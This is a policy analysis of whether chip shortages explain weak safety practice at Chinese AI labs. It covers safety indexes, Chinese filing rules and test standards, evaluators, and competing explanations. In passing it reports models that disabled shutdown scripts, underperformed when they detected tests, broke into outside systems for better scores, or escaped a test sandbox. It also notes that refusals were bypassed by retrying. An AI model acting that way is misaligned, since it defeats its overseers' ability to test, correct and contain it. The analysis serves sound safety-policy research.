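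Another objection is that the index rewards documents more than conduct. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai received some credit in the safety frameworks domain for signing commitments that one reviewer called generic. Anthropic had the highest grade in that domain even after it weakened its promise to pause development. However, the reviewers severely criticised that change, and they gave Alibaba credit for its response to the ROME agent's cryptocurrency mining. The indicators for incidents and military use also give conduct more weight.

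The institute holds DeepSeek, which has a few hundred employees, to the same standards as Google. This is reasonable for judging danger, because a criminal can do as much harm with a small company's model as with a large one's. But uniform standards are a less reasonable way to judge effort, because a small company has to assign a much larger share of its staff to the same safety work.

The index also depends on a small panel. In 2025 the institute required at least three reviewers for each domain. If one of three reviewers raised a grade from a D to a C, the domain score would rise by 0.33 and the overall score by almost 0.06, enough to change the order of Z.ai and Alibaba. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, which may help reviewers grade candidly, but outsiders can't see how much they disagreed.

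Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share those concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. The index does mark companies down for fully releasing weights without tamper-resistant safeguards, which affects DeepSeek and Z.ai as well. But it also gives credit for letting customers run a model privately and for giving outside researchers access. Two reviewers in 2025 questioned the credit for researcher access because they thought releasing frontier model weights might do more harm than good.

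Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. There is less sign of that influence in China, since neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek answered the survey in the last two editions.

### What the grades can show about compute

None of the 37 indicators measures how much compute, money or staff time a company spends on making its own models safe. A low grade could therefore mean that a company has too few chips for testing, has enough chips but doesn't test, or tests but publishes nothing.

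Much of the grade has little to do with chips anyway. Safety frameworks, governance and information sharing contain 18 of the 37 indicators and make up half of the overall score. A company can write a risk plan, protect whistleblowers and publish its rules for model behaviour without using an AI chip. If DeepSeek earned an A in those three domains and scored zero in the others, its average would be

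(3 × 4.0 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 2.0,

which is a C, roughly Google DeepMind's result. Keeping the promises in its new risk plan would take some compute, but writing them would not. DeepSeek's failing grade is thus weak evidence that it lacks the chips for safety work.

The Chinese companies' scores do not rise with their access to chips either. Alibaba, which has its own cloud, scored slightly below both Z.ai and DeepSeek in 2025 and tied with Z.ai in 2026. It finished well ahead of DeepSeek in 2026, which is consistent with the scarcity claim, but so did Z.ai, which is short of chips. These comparisons cover only three companies, two of which did not answer the survey, so they can't establish whether chip scarcity affects safety practice.

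The institute could make the index more useful here by adding two survey questions: what share of its compute a company used for safety work in the past six months, and whether it cancelled or delayed any safety tests because it lacked chips. Anthropic has already published a figure that answers the first question. Z.ai would be the obvious company to ask the second, since it is the only Chinese company that answers the survey.

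## What Chinese rules require labs to test and filter

Alibaba and DeepSeek can decline to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, but they must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The CAC's rules largely determine which safety tests a Chinese lab has to run. They deal mainly with a model's output, especially on politics, and require little on weapons, hacking or loss of human control.

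### From model to public service

The main regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. It requires a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In practice, the requirement covers any general chatbot, and filing works much like applying for a licence.

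The company applies to its provincial CAC office with a report of its own security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, and its lists of blocked keywords and test questions. Officials review the documents and test the model themselves before sending the application to the national CAC. If the national CAC accepts it, the service is added to a public list.

The CAC can delay launches. In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules, then released several major products once the rules took effect, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

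A company whose model fails can retrain it, add filters and try again, but it can't launch until the regulator is satisfied. If a service produces illegal content after launch, the provider has to stop generating the content, remove it, correct the model and report the case. Regulators can issue a warning or, in serious cases, suspend the service. The CAC lists the services it accepts but not those it rejects, so outsiders can't tell how often models fail or why.

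### The test behind the filing

The detailed requirements are in a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is "recommended", and its Chinese text, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), marks both the list of risks and the assessment methods as informative, meaning they are guidance. But labs have good reason to follow it, because the assessment itself is compulsory and officials need something to judge it by.

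The standard has 31 risk categories and calls for at least 2,000 test questions and 10,000 blocked keywords, according to the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published an earlier version in 2024, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. That version used the same numbers and set the pass marks below.

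| Part of the 2024 test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

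For the third part, staff draw 1,000 questions at random from the bank of 2,000, put them to the model and read the answers. They then check samples of the same size with keywords and with a classifier. The last two parts stop a company from passing with a model that refuses everything, because the model must also answer ordinary questions about subjects such as Chinese history and culture.

Even if each check used a fresh sample, the model would write only 3,600 answers. At 2,000 tokens each and the DeepSeek V4 Pro price used earlier, generating them would cost about $25. Reading 1,000 answers would take one person five days at 200 a day, and checking the training data would take longer. The required tests, like the voluntary ones, therefore use mostly staff time, so a chip shortage would not prevent a lab from running them.

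The 2024 document did cover chips in another way, by requiring companies to assess the security of the supply chain for the hardware and software their models run on.

### Political content comes first

The 2024 list puts its 31 risks into five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The first group has eight risks, including subversion, separatism and damage to the country's image, as well as terrorism and obscenity. A company needed at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups but only 20 on each of the others. The socialist-values group thus took up at least

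8 × 50 = 400 questions,

a fifth of the minimum bank.

No category covers biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or a model that escapes control. A tester could classify a question about nerve agents as terrorism, but the document set no minimum for such questions. If a company included 20 of them in its bank of 2,000, about 10 would appear in a random sample of 1,000. A model that gave a usable recipe every time would lose one percentage point and could still pass that part of the test.

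Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that the final 2025 national standards still concentrated on current harms, not emerging frontier risks. A related draft standard on training data counts censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety, according to *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese technology policy.

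Senior officials have similar priorities. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* reported that in September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named six risks from AI and put political security first and cyberattacks second. None of the six headings was about biological weapons.

Regulation appears to drive companies' spending on safety products. The Chinese consultancy 数世咨询 surveyed suppliers of security products for large models and found that demand rose sharply in 2025, mainly because of compliance. That market does not include research inside the labs, but in May 2026 Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* also described the industry as focused on practical matters such as chip restrictions, model filing and content compliance.

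### Open weights, internal models and foreign customers

The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in China. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* defines such services to include chatbots and access through a programming interface.

The filing rules apply to public services, so they do not require a lab to test for dangerous abilities before it uploads a model's weights. DeepSeek has to file its own chatbot, and a Chinese company that runs DeepSeek's weights as a public service is responsible for that service. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or track their spread. They want a permanent centre to assess those risks, Concordia AI reported. The proposed export controls on AI models could require a licence for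 some releases.

The Measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a lab can run a new model internally for months without filing it. This is a serious gap in protection against loss of control, because agents can cause harm during training and testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

A separate regulation from April 2026 partly fills the gap. It requires companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they proceed. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) notes that the regulation's effect will depend on details still to come, including standards for risk assessment and review procedures.

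The Measures also don't cover services sold only to customers outside China, and a growing share of the labs' revenue comes from abroad. If a lab sells the same model elsewhere, the refusals it trained for the Chinese market carry over, but it can use different filters in each market.

### What changed in 2026

Chinese authorities paid much more attention to severe risks in 2026, mostly in non-binding documents. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned of "extreme loss of control", citing models that had escaped their test environments and attacked real systems. She also said AI was lowering the barrier to entry in biology and genetics, according to Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). She presented this as a danger to research ethics and did not mention weapons.

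Two weeks later TC260 issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it wrote under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The first version, in 2024, said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added that AI's intelligence might make a sudden leap, and introduced the principle of preventing loss of control.

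TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives more concrete cases than the earlier version, including models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke into outside systems to improve their scores. It also warns that agents could start cyberattacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. But it calls the promotion of AI development the first priority and favours regulatory "sandboxes" that leave room for mistakes.

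Under an appendix on managing agents, each agent should have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and a person should approve high-risk actions, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*.

The framework is guidance. Carnegie Endowment researchers said the same of the 2025 version, but thought it could preview future standards and perhaps regulations. That may already be happening with agents. A May 2026 policy from the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry tells developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. Outlook India reported in September that China had begun drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety. TC260 had earlier published a report that identified 11 threats to agents and proposed eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years.

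| Measure | Date | Binding? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | August 2023 | Yes | Filing and content of public services |
| Labelling standard | September 2025 | Yes | Marking AI-generated content |
| Basic Safety Requirements | November 2025 | Recommended, but important for filing | Training data, answers and refusals |
| Ethics review measures | April 2026 | Yes | Review of research projects |
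| Policy on agents | May 2026 | Sets duties; no penalties reported | Control of agents' actions |
| AI companion regulation | July 2026 | Yes | Emotional services and child protection |
| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | No | All risks, including loss of control |
| Agent safety standard | In drafting | Yes, once in force | Safety of agents |

A broader AI law could make more of this guidance mandatory. Two groups of legal scholars have proposed provisions on extreme risks for such a law, but the government has not said whether or when it will pass one. The revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

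Chinese officials also connect US export controls with safety. Unlike Graylin's contacts in Shanghai, they complain about access to technology rather than about labs that lack the resources to run their tests. The framework lists the controls as a safety risk because they could cut off chips, software and tools. Wang and Chen complained that such restrictions divide the world's AI supply chain or widen gaps between countries.

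### The evaluators and their access

Several Chinese institutions can test for the dangers that the filing rules leave out. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has the most regular programme, but it has not always covered frontier risks. Its first benchmark, in April 2024, included tests of whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity. The first update of 2025 reported only on hallucination, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. CAICT's expanded benchmark of February 2026 added severe risks back, but the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of them. AI Safety in China reported that CAICT had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in 2025 because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

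Shanghai AI Laboratory trains large models itself, which helps it test them but also makes it a possible competitor of the companies it would evaluate. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the AI safety working group that TC260 set up in March 2026, with vice-chairs from CAICT, the national cyber emergency team and other state bodies. The people who test models can therefore influence future standards even though they don't approve releases.

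The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Yi Zeng, works more on defining the risks. Its ForesightSafety Bench covers autonomous agents and catastrophic risks. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) represents such institutions abroad but doesn't test models itself.

Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand access to other companies' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect the regulator's approval. There is no public sign that the other three have such powers. China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The CAC can delay a launch, but it mainly checks content. The institutions that study catastrophic risks depend on a lab's cooperation or on weights the lab has already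 published.

In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the sandbox in which the UK AI Security Institute was testing it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The filing test would not have required Moonshot to look for that behaviour.

### How the rules shape a lab's choices

A lab that does only what the rules require will test its model's political answers thoroughly and may not test at all whether the model helps with weapons. Doubling the lab's supply of chips would not change this, because the weapons tests would still be optional. The rules can therefore produce the same uneven safety record that people in the industry attribute to a lack of chips.

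The rules don't fully explain labs' safety practices, because a lab can do more than the law requires. Z.ai and DeepSeek face the same filing rules, yet CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted misuse better than DeepSeek's models. ByteDance's Seed announced its department for weapons and agent risks in October 2026, when no binding rule required one. The announcement came a few weeks after Wang's warning and the new framework, so Seed may have been preparing for stricter rules, though the summer's accidents with American agents gave it another reason to act.

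The mandatory agent standard could help separate the effect of regulation from that of the chip shortage. If DeepSeek and Moonshot begin running agent safety tests when the standard takes effect, while still short of chips, the shortage was not what had kept them from testing earlier. If they ask for exemptions or delays because they lack compute, that would be some direct evidence for the scarcity claim, which currently lacks it.

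## Chips or other causes: comparing the explanations

A chip shortage is one of at least eight possible reasons a Chinese lab might do little safety work. The mandatory standard for agents will help test another reason, regulation, but it is still being drafted. For now, the best method is to compare companies, and successive models from the same company, to see which explanation fits.

### What each explanation predicts

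All eight explanations predict that DeepSeek would publish few safety tests, so the small number it has published is not evidence for one explanation over another. For each explanation, the table gives a prediction that distinguishes it from the others.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Chip scarcity | A lab cuts the safety work that uses most chips, keeps the rest, and resumes the cut work when supply improves |
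| Lack of money | Hiring of specialists suffers as much as computing; a funding round helps even if the chip supply stays the same |
| Regulation aimed at other risks | Thorough tests of political content beside few tests on weapons; a change when a new rule takes effect |
| Open release | A lab protects its closed models better than its open ones, in any country |
| Size and age | Small, young companies do badly even with plenty of chips, and improve as they grow |
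| Commercial rivalry | Labs shorten tests or weaken promises when a competitor is close, however many chips they have |
| Trailing the frontier | A lab starts testing for a danger when its model comes near the best in that field |
| Low priority for catastrophic risk | Even free steps are missing, and new resources go to other work |

Several causes can act together, and some lead to others. A chip shortage encourages open release and can leave a lab behind its rivals. If the lab then skips testing its model for weapons risks because stronger models are already on sale, the shortage contributed to that decision, even though the lab had enough chips to run the test.

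### Companies outside China

xAI can buy the chips that Chinese labs can't. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the company, now part of SpaceXAI, was in talks to supply the US Defense Department with computing capacity worth several billion dollars. A company with that much capacity to offer could easily run a set of tests that costs a few thousand dollars. Yet xAI failed the 2026 safety index. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and no tests of whether its models could automate AI research.

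Mistral scored lower still, and no American ban stops it from buying chips. It is a less convincing comparison than xAI because it may be short of compute for ordinary commercial reasons. Transformer reported that Microsoft had committed several billion dollars to help Mistral build data centres in Europe. The Future of Life Institute also found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, which points to the company's priorities as an explanation for its low score.

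These two companies show that safety practice can be weak without a chip ban. The ban could still affect safety practice in China, since a Chinese lab could have both xAI's problems and a chip shortage.

Company age fits the index results surprisingly well. The three companies that failed, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were all founded in 2023 and are the youngest of the nine. New companies may not yet have built safety teams or written policies. But Anthropic, which leads the index, is two years younger than Z.ai. Its founders made safety part of the company's stated purpose from the start, so a young company can do this work if it wants to.

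Rivalry affects even the companies with the most chips. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger limit. Some made a pause depend on what competitors do. None of the four is subject to a chip ban, so a ban cannot explain these changes.

Chinese labs are under commercial pressure too. In the unconfirmed transcript published by The Low Down, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says that too many Chinese companies build base models, that three or four will remain, and that prices are already low enough for a price war. DeepSeek itself seems less hurried than most; ChinaTalk reports that its researchers rarely work overtime and that Liang turns down projects outside the company's main goal. If rivalry were the main reason for weak safety work, DeepSeek should do better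 on safety than more hurried labs, and outside tests give no sign that it does. However, the account of DeepSeek as unhurried comes from Liang's pitch to investors.

### Better- and worse-supplied labs in China

Alibaba and ByteDance have better access to chips than the startups. Big Chinese technology firms increasingly buy Nvidia's export-controlled B300 chips directly instead of through intermediaries, according to a Chinese press report summarised in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a news digest from a Georgetown University project. The summary does not name the firms.

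Alibaba and ByteDance have both taken steps on safety that the scarcity claim would lead us to expect. Alibaba released guard models, and the Future of Life Institute credits it with safety work in both the Qwen team and the group's security department. The institute also found that Alibaba discloses more than its peers about its models' misaligned behaviour. ByteDance set up a department for severe risks and promised it plenty of compute.

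But Alibaba and ByteDance also have more money and staff than DeepSeek and Moonshot, so a shortage of either predicts the same result as a shortage of chips. The result is also uneven, since Alibaba finished ahead of DeepSeek in only one of the last two indexes, and Moonshot reduced its model's hacking skills despite its chip shortage.

Lack of money has become a poor explanation, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have raised so much that any of them could now pay for a small safety team. Liang put 20 billion yuan into DeepSeek's first outside funding round and Tencent put in 10 billion, according to the article that Sinocism translated. Moonshot was raising $1 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $18 billion, about four times its value less than three months earlier, according to ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026). Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, but its market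 value rose from $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, according to CAISI.

A lack of money may still have limited data labelling before the funding round. Liang told investors that DeepSeek could not afford as much high-quality labelling as American companies, though he later said that time was the real limit and that half of the company's core researchers were labelling data. Safety training also needs carefully labelled examples, so it would have competed for the same people. If money had been the main obstacle, safety should have improved after the funding round. A Beijing group still found safety gaps in a DeepSeek model in October, about five months after the round closed, but that may be too soon to judge.

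Z.ai is the hardest case for the scarcity claim to explain, because it is also short of chips and its GLM-5.2 resisted misuse better than DeepSeek's models in CAISI's tests. Several differences could account for this. Z.ai was founded in 2019, so it has had four more years than DeepSeek to build up staff and procedures. It answers to shareholders and sells to companies that want agents they can trust. The Future of Life Institute reports that Z.ai has built some safety research into its products and has some protection against dangers from models it uses internally. Z.ai may also have more chips than outsiders think.

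Z.ai is ahead on safety only among Chinese labs. Its record therefore shows that a lab short of chips can do some safety work well, but not how much more it would do with a larger supply.

### The same labs over time

Comparing successive models from one lab removes some differences between companies, such as who founded them and where they operate. But the comparison works only if outsiders know how the lab's chip supply changed, which they don't for DeepSeek. Testers broke through its models' defences about as easily in 2026 as in 2025. In that time DeepSeek roughly doubled its staff and began to get Huawei chips, but nobody has published how many Nvidia chips it gained or lost.

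Moonshot published safety results for Kimi K2 in July 2025 and apparently none for K2.5 in January 2026. Its clearest chip shortage came in July 2026, and in October 2026 it announced the cuts to K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. If chip scarcity caused the gap in published results, the gap should have appeared after the shortage became severe. It appeared six months earlier, before the $1 billion fundraising, so lack of money fits the order of events better. Regulation could explain the October cuts, which came a week after Beijing proposed export controls on AI that writes malicious code.

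Z.ai published no hacking results for GLM-5.2 in June 2026, but in August it published three for GLM-5.3 and delayed releasing the weights on safety grounds. No report suggests that its chip supply improved much in between, but the model had become much better at attacking software.

The American ban on Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 affected every Chinese lab at once. If losing access to new chips weakened safety work quickly, labs should have published fewer tests in the following months. Instead, Moonshot published its results for K2 in July and DeepSeek published its safety report on R1 in September. This is weak evidence against the scarcity claim, because labs kept the chips they already had and may have finished some of the tests before the ban.

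### Steps that need no chips

A lab that is short of chips should first drop the work that needs many of them and keep the work that needs none. Yet DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have not taken several steps that need no chips. The Future of Life Institute recommends that all three publish a full safety framework and a policy to protect whistleblowers, and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer its survey. Meanwhile, Z.ai and DeepSeek had enough chips for work that also makes a product better. Z.ai ran hundreds of long hacking tasks, and DeepSeek let AI agents look for ways to cheat in its training tasks.

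This pattern fits a low priority on safety better than a shortage of chips. A shortage could still matter, since a lab could neglect paperwork out of indifference and also lack the compute for a large alignment experiment. But a company that won't spend a few days on a policy document seems unlikely to give up thousands of chip-hours for research on loss of control.

Visitors' accounts also suggest that safety is a low priority. bayesiansapien (2026), a summary of the Interconnects visit to Chinese labs, reports that researchers responded to questions about long-term AI risk with "simple confusion." Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, gave a milder account in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, saying that people in Chinese AI think more about useful applications and less about when human-level AI will arrive or whether AI will rapidly improve itself.

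DeepSeek does not match Tse's description. According to The Low Down's transcript, Liang believes that AI can speed up AI research and that progress may then become non-linear, and he wants each model to help build the next. In the United States, people who expect this often treat it as the main reason to worry about losing control, but the dangers did not come up over four hours with investors. Safety may therefore be a low priority for some researchers because they do not expect very powerful AI soon, and for others because they expect it but are not especially worried.

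The low-priority explanation can also easily become circular, if the only evidence that a lab cares little about safety is its weak safety record. Independent evidence would include what leaders say in private, what managers reward, and which proposals they turn down. The visitors' accounts and Liang's transcript provide a little of this, but no outsider has seen how any of the labs sets its budget. Evidence about priorities can also become outdated quickly. Paul Triolo, in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, found that Chinese thinking had changed a good deal since the 2025 Shanghai conference.

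### The cases together

| Comparison | Difference in chips | Safety record | Confounders |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI and the leading US labs | None of them banned from buying | xAI fails the index; the leaders score a C or C+ | Age, leadership, xAI's missing survey reply |
| Mistral and DeepSeek | Only DeepSeek is subject to the ban | Both fail; Mistral scores lower | Small size, Mistral's possible lack of compute, missing survey replies |
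| Alibaba and DeepSeek | Alibaba better supplied | Alibaba slightly lower in 2025, higher in 2026 | Money, staff, age, a cloud business |
| ByteDance and Moonshot | ByteDance better supplied | New safety department at one, curbs on hacking at the other | Size, closed models at ByteDance, no shared test |
| Z.ai and DeepSeek | Both short; Z.ai's supply uncertain | Z.ai's model resists misuse better | Later release, older company, stock market listing |
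| DeepSeek, 2025 to 2026 | Unknown | Simple jailbreaks still work | Different tests and models, twice the staff |
| Moonshot, K2 to K3.1 Pro | Clear shortage in July 2026 | Published tests, then apparently none, then curbs on hacking | New money, draft export rules |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | No known change | Hacking results and a delayed release | Much stronger hacking skills, publicity |
| Free and costly steps at one lab | Free steps need none | Several free steps missing | Secrecy, reliance on the regulator |

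The cases give little support to the idea that chips are the main cause, but they cannot show how large the effect of chips is. That effect is

effect = safety work with enough chips − safety work with too few chips,

for the same lab at the same time. Only one of the two situations ever happens, so researchers have to estimate the other from companies that resemble the lab. No company has DeepSeek's owner, staff, regulator and customers but twice its chips.

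Nine companies are too few for statistics to separate the eight causes. A model with a weight for each cause and a starting score would have nine unknown numbers, and the index grades only nine companies. A researcher could normally choose those numbers to match every grade exactly, whatever the real causes were, so the match would prove nothing. Dropping some causes would avoid this problem, but the result would then depend on which ones the researcher dropped. Chance could also explain why Alibaba ranks first among the three Chinese companies, since a random order would put it first a third of the time.

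The rule on rented chips that took effect in November 2026 could provide a better comparison. It should affect a lab that rents Nvidia chips abroad, as Moonshot allegedly does, more than one that uses domestic chips, as Z.ai reportedly does. Researchers could count the voluntary safety tests each company runs per release and calculate

(Moonshot after − Moonshot before) − (Z.ai after − Z.ai before).

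Subtracting Z.ai's change would remove the effect of anything that influenced both companies equally, such as a new Chinese regulation, but not the effect of something that influenced only one. The researchers would also need private records, because neither company publishes such a count.

### Trailing the frontier

A lab whose model is several months behind may see little point in testing it for severe dangers. Models with similar abilities are already on sale, and their developers have published what they found. If no catastrophe has followed, another test might seem like wasted effort. In a simple form,

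value of a test = chance that it reveals a new danger × harm the lab could then prevent.

The chance of a new discovery looks small for a lab behind the frontier. None of the four Chinese labs appears to have publicly given this as a reason to test less, but it would be an understandable business judgment, and it would reduce testing regardless of chip supply.

According to the British government's AISI in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are about as good at hacking as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. For most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months.

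The estimate is based on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model even when it came out. AISI puts less weight on the network results because it had fewer of these simulations.

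Other estimates are similar. Uren puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind the American frontier, based on the joint British and American tests. In its broader trends report, UK AISI uses outside data to estimate a gap of four to eight months between open and closed models.

Z.ai behaved as this explanation predicts with GLM-5.3, which came close to the best American models. Moonshot went against the prediction with Kimi K3, which was the strongest open-weight model at building exploits when it appeared. Moonshot released the weights without publicly giving safety as a reason to wait. xAI and Mistral both trail the leaders and do little safety work, which fits the explanation, but the fact that they are young companies would explain it equally well.

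The main objection is that leading and trailing models reach the public under different conditions. Opus 4.6 runs behind Anthropic's filters and account checks. If few people have used it to attack companies, those protections may be the reason. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies that can control access to their models, which is no longer true once the weights are public. In AISI's tests, V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

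A trailing lab that releases open weights is therefore often the first to make a capability available without a provider's controls. It has to consider what happens when no one monitors how the model is used, and it can't learn that from the leading lab's experience.

Price also affects the danger. AISI estimates that one long attempt at the network attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. Each would probably get less far, but an attacker may need only one success.

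The leaders' tests are also more useful for judging some dangers than others. If Opus 4.6 can build a certain exploit, a model of equal skill probably can too. But whether a model refuses the request, cheats on its tasks or tries to escape a sandbox depends on how its developer trained it, so a lab can't learn this from tests of someone else's model.

Finally, a trailing lab that relied on the leader's findings should have taken them as a warning, because recent frontier models have revealed more danger. The Future of Life Institute describes how Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws, in some cases for less than $50 a run, and how companies judged such models too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. In August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which Anthropic found built complete exploits almost as often as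 Mythos Preview on one benchmark.

AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. If they need D months to fix the flaws that a new level of hacking skill can exploit, and open models reach that level after g months, then

months of exposure = D − g, or zero if g is larger.

If D is six months, a 10-month gap leaves no exposure, while a four-month gap leaves two months of exposure. The excuse for not testing weakens as the gap closes. AISI cautions that its estimate covers only hacking and does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

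### Whether more chips would buy more safety

Chinese labs may get more chips even if Washington doesn't want them to. In July 2026, Triolo expected them to have more domestic chips for training and serving models by the end of the year, and better access to Nvidia hardware abroad. The November rule could now prevent that improvement in access abroad. It is unclear what the labs would do with a larger supply.

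A lab can spend more on safety and still produce a more dangerous model. Take a lab with 1,000 units of compute that gives 2 percent to safety and the rest to everything else. Suppose its models become more dangerous in proportion to the other compute, C, and that safety compute, S, removes part of the danger:

danger left = 100 × (C / 980) / (1 + S / 20).

At present C is 980 and S is 20, so the remaining danger is 50. The table shows what happens if the lab's chip supply triples. The last column shows the result if danger instead grows with the square root of C.

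| Case | Safety share | Safety compute | Other compute | Danger left | Danger left, slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2% | 20 | 980 | 50 | 50 |
| Three times the chips, smaller share | 1.5% | 45 | 2,955 | 93 | 53 |
| Three times the chips, same share | 2% | 60 | 2,940 | 75 | 43 |
| Three times the chips, larger share | 3.3% | 99 | 2,901 | 50 | 29 |

In the second row, safety compute more than doubles, which fulfills the promise of more safety work, but its share falls and the danger rises by 86 percent. To keep the danger at 50, the lab would have to raise its safety share to 3.3 percent. The numbers are invented, and the last column shows how much the result depends on them. If danger grows more slowly with compute, keeping the same share is enough to make the lab's models safer.

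The case that more chips would help safety is strongest for research. A lab that had cut large alignment experiments during a shortage could restart them. It could also repeat safety training when a first attempt failed. Researchers who want to run large experiments would have more reason to join. A lab that could serve all its customers itself might keep its strongest model closed and run it behind its own filters. All this could happen even at a company that puts profit first and cares no more about safety than it does today.

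The opposite case is that more chips would not improve safety. Liang says he wants each DeepSeek model to speed up work on the next, and the researchers who complained to visitors about chips did not mention testing. Most of the missing safety steps need little compute, so extra chips would not lead labs to take them, as xAI's record suggests. More chips would also help Chinese labs catch up with the frontier, and since they usually publish their weights, defenders would have less time to prepare.

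Liang said that exploratory work needs very few chips because it depends on ideas, which weakens the chip-scarcity explanation even for research. He was talking about how models learn, but some alignment research is similar, and a lab could start it now.

Chip scarcity and other causes may each explain shortfalls in different kinds of safety work. Extra chips would probably increase the compute that labs spend on safety experiments but would do little to improve refusals, weapons tests or disclosure. Most of the new supply would go to serving customers and training the next model, unless a regulator, a customer or the lab's own leaders insisted on a larger share for safety.
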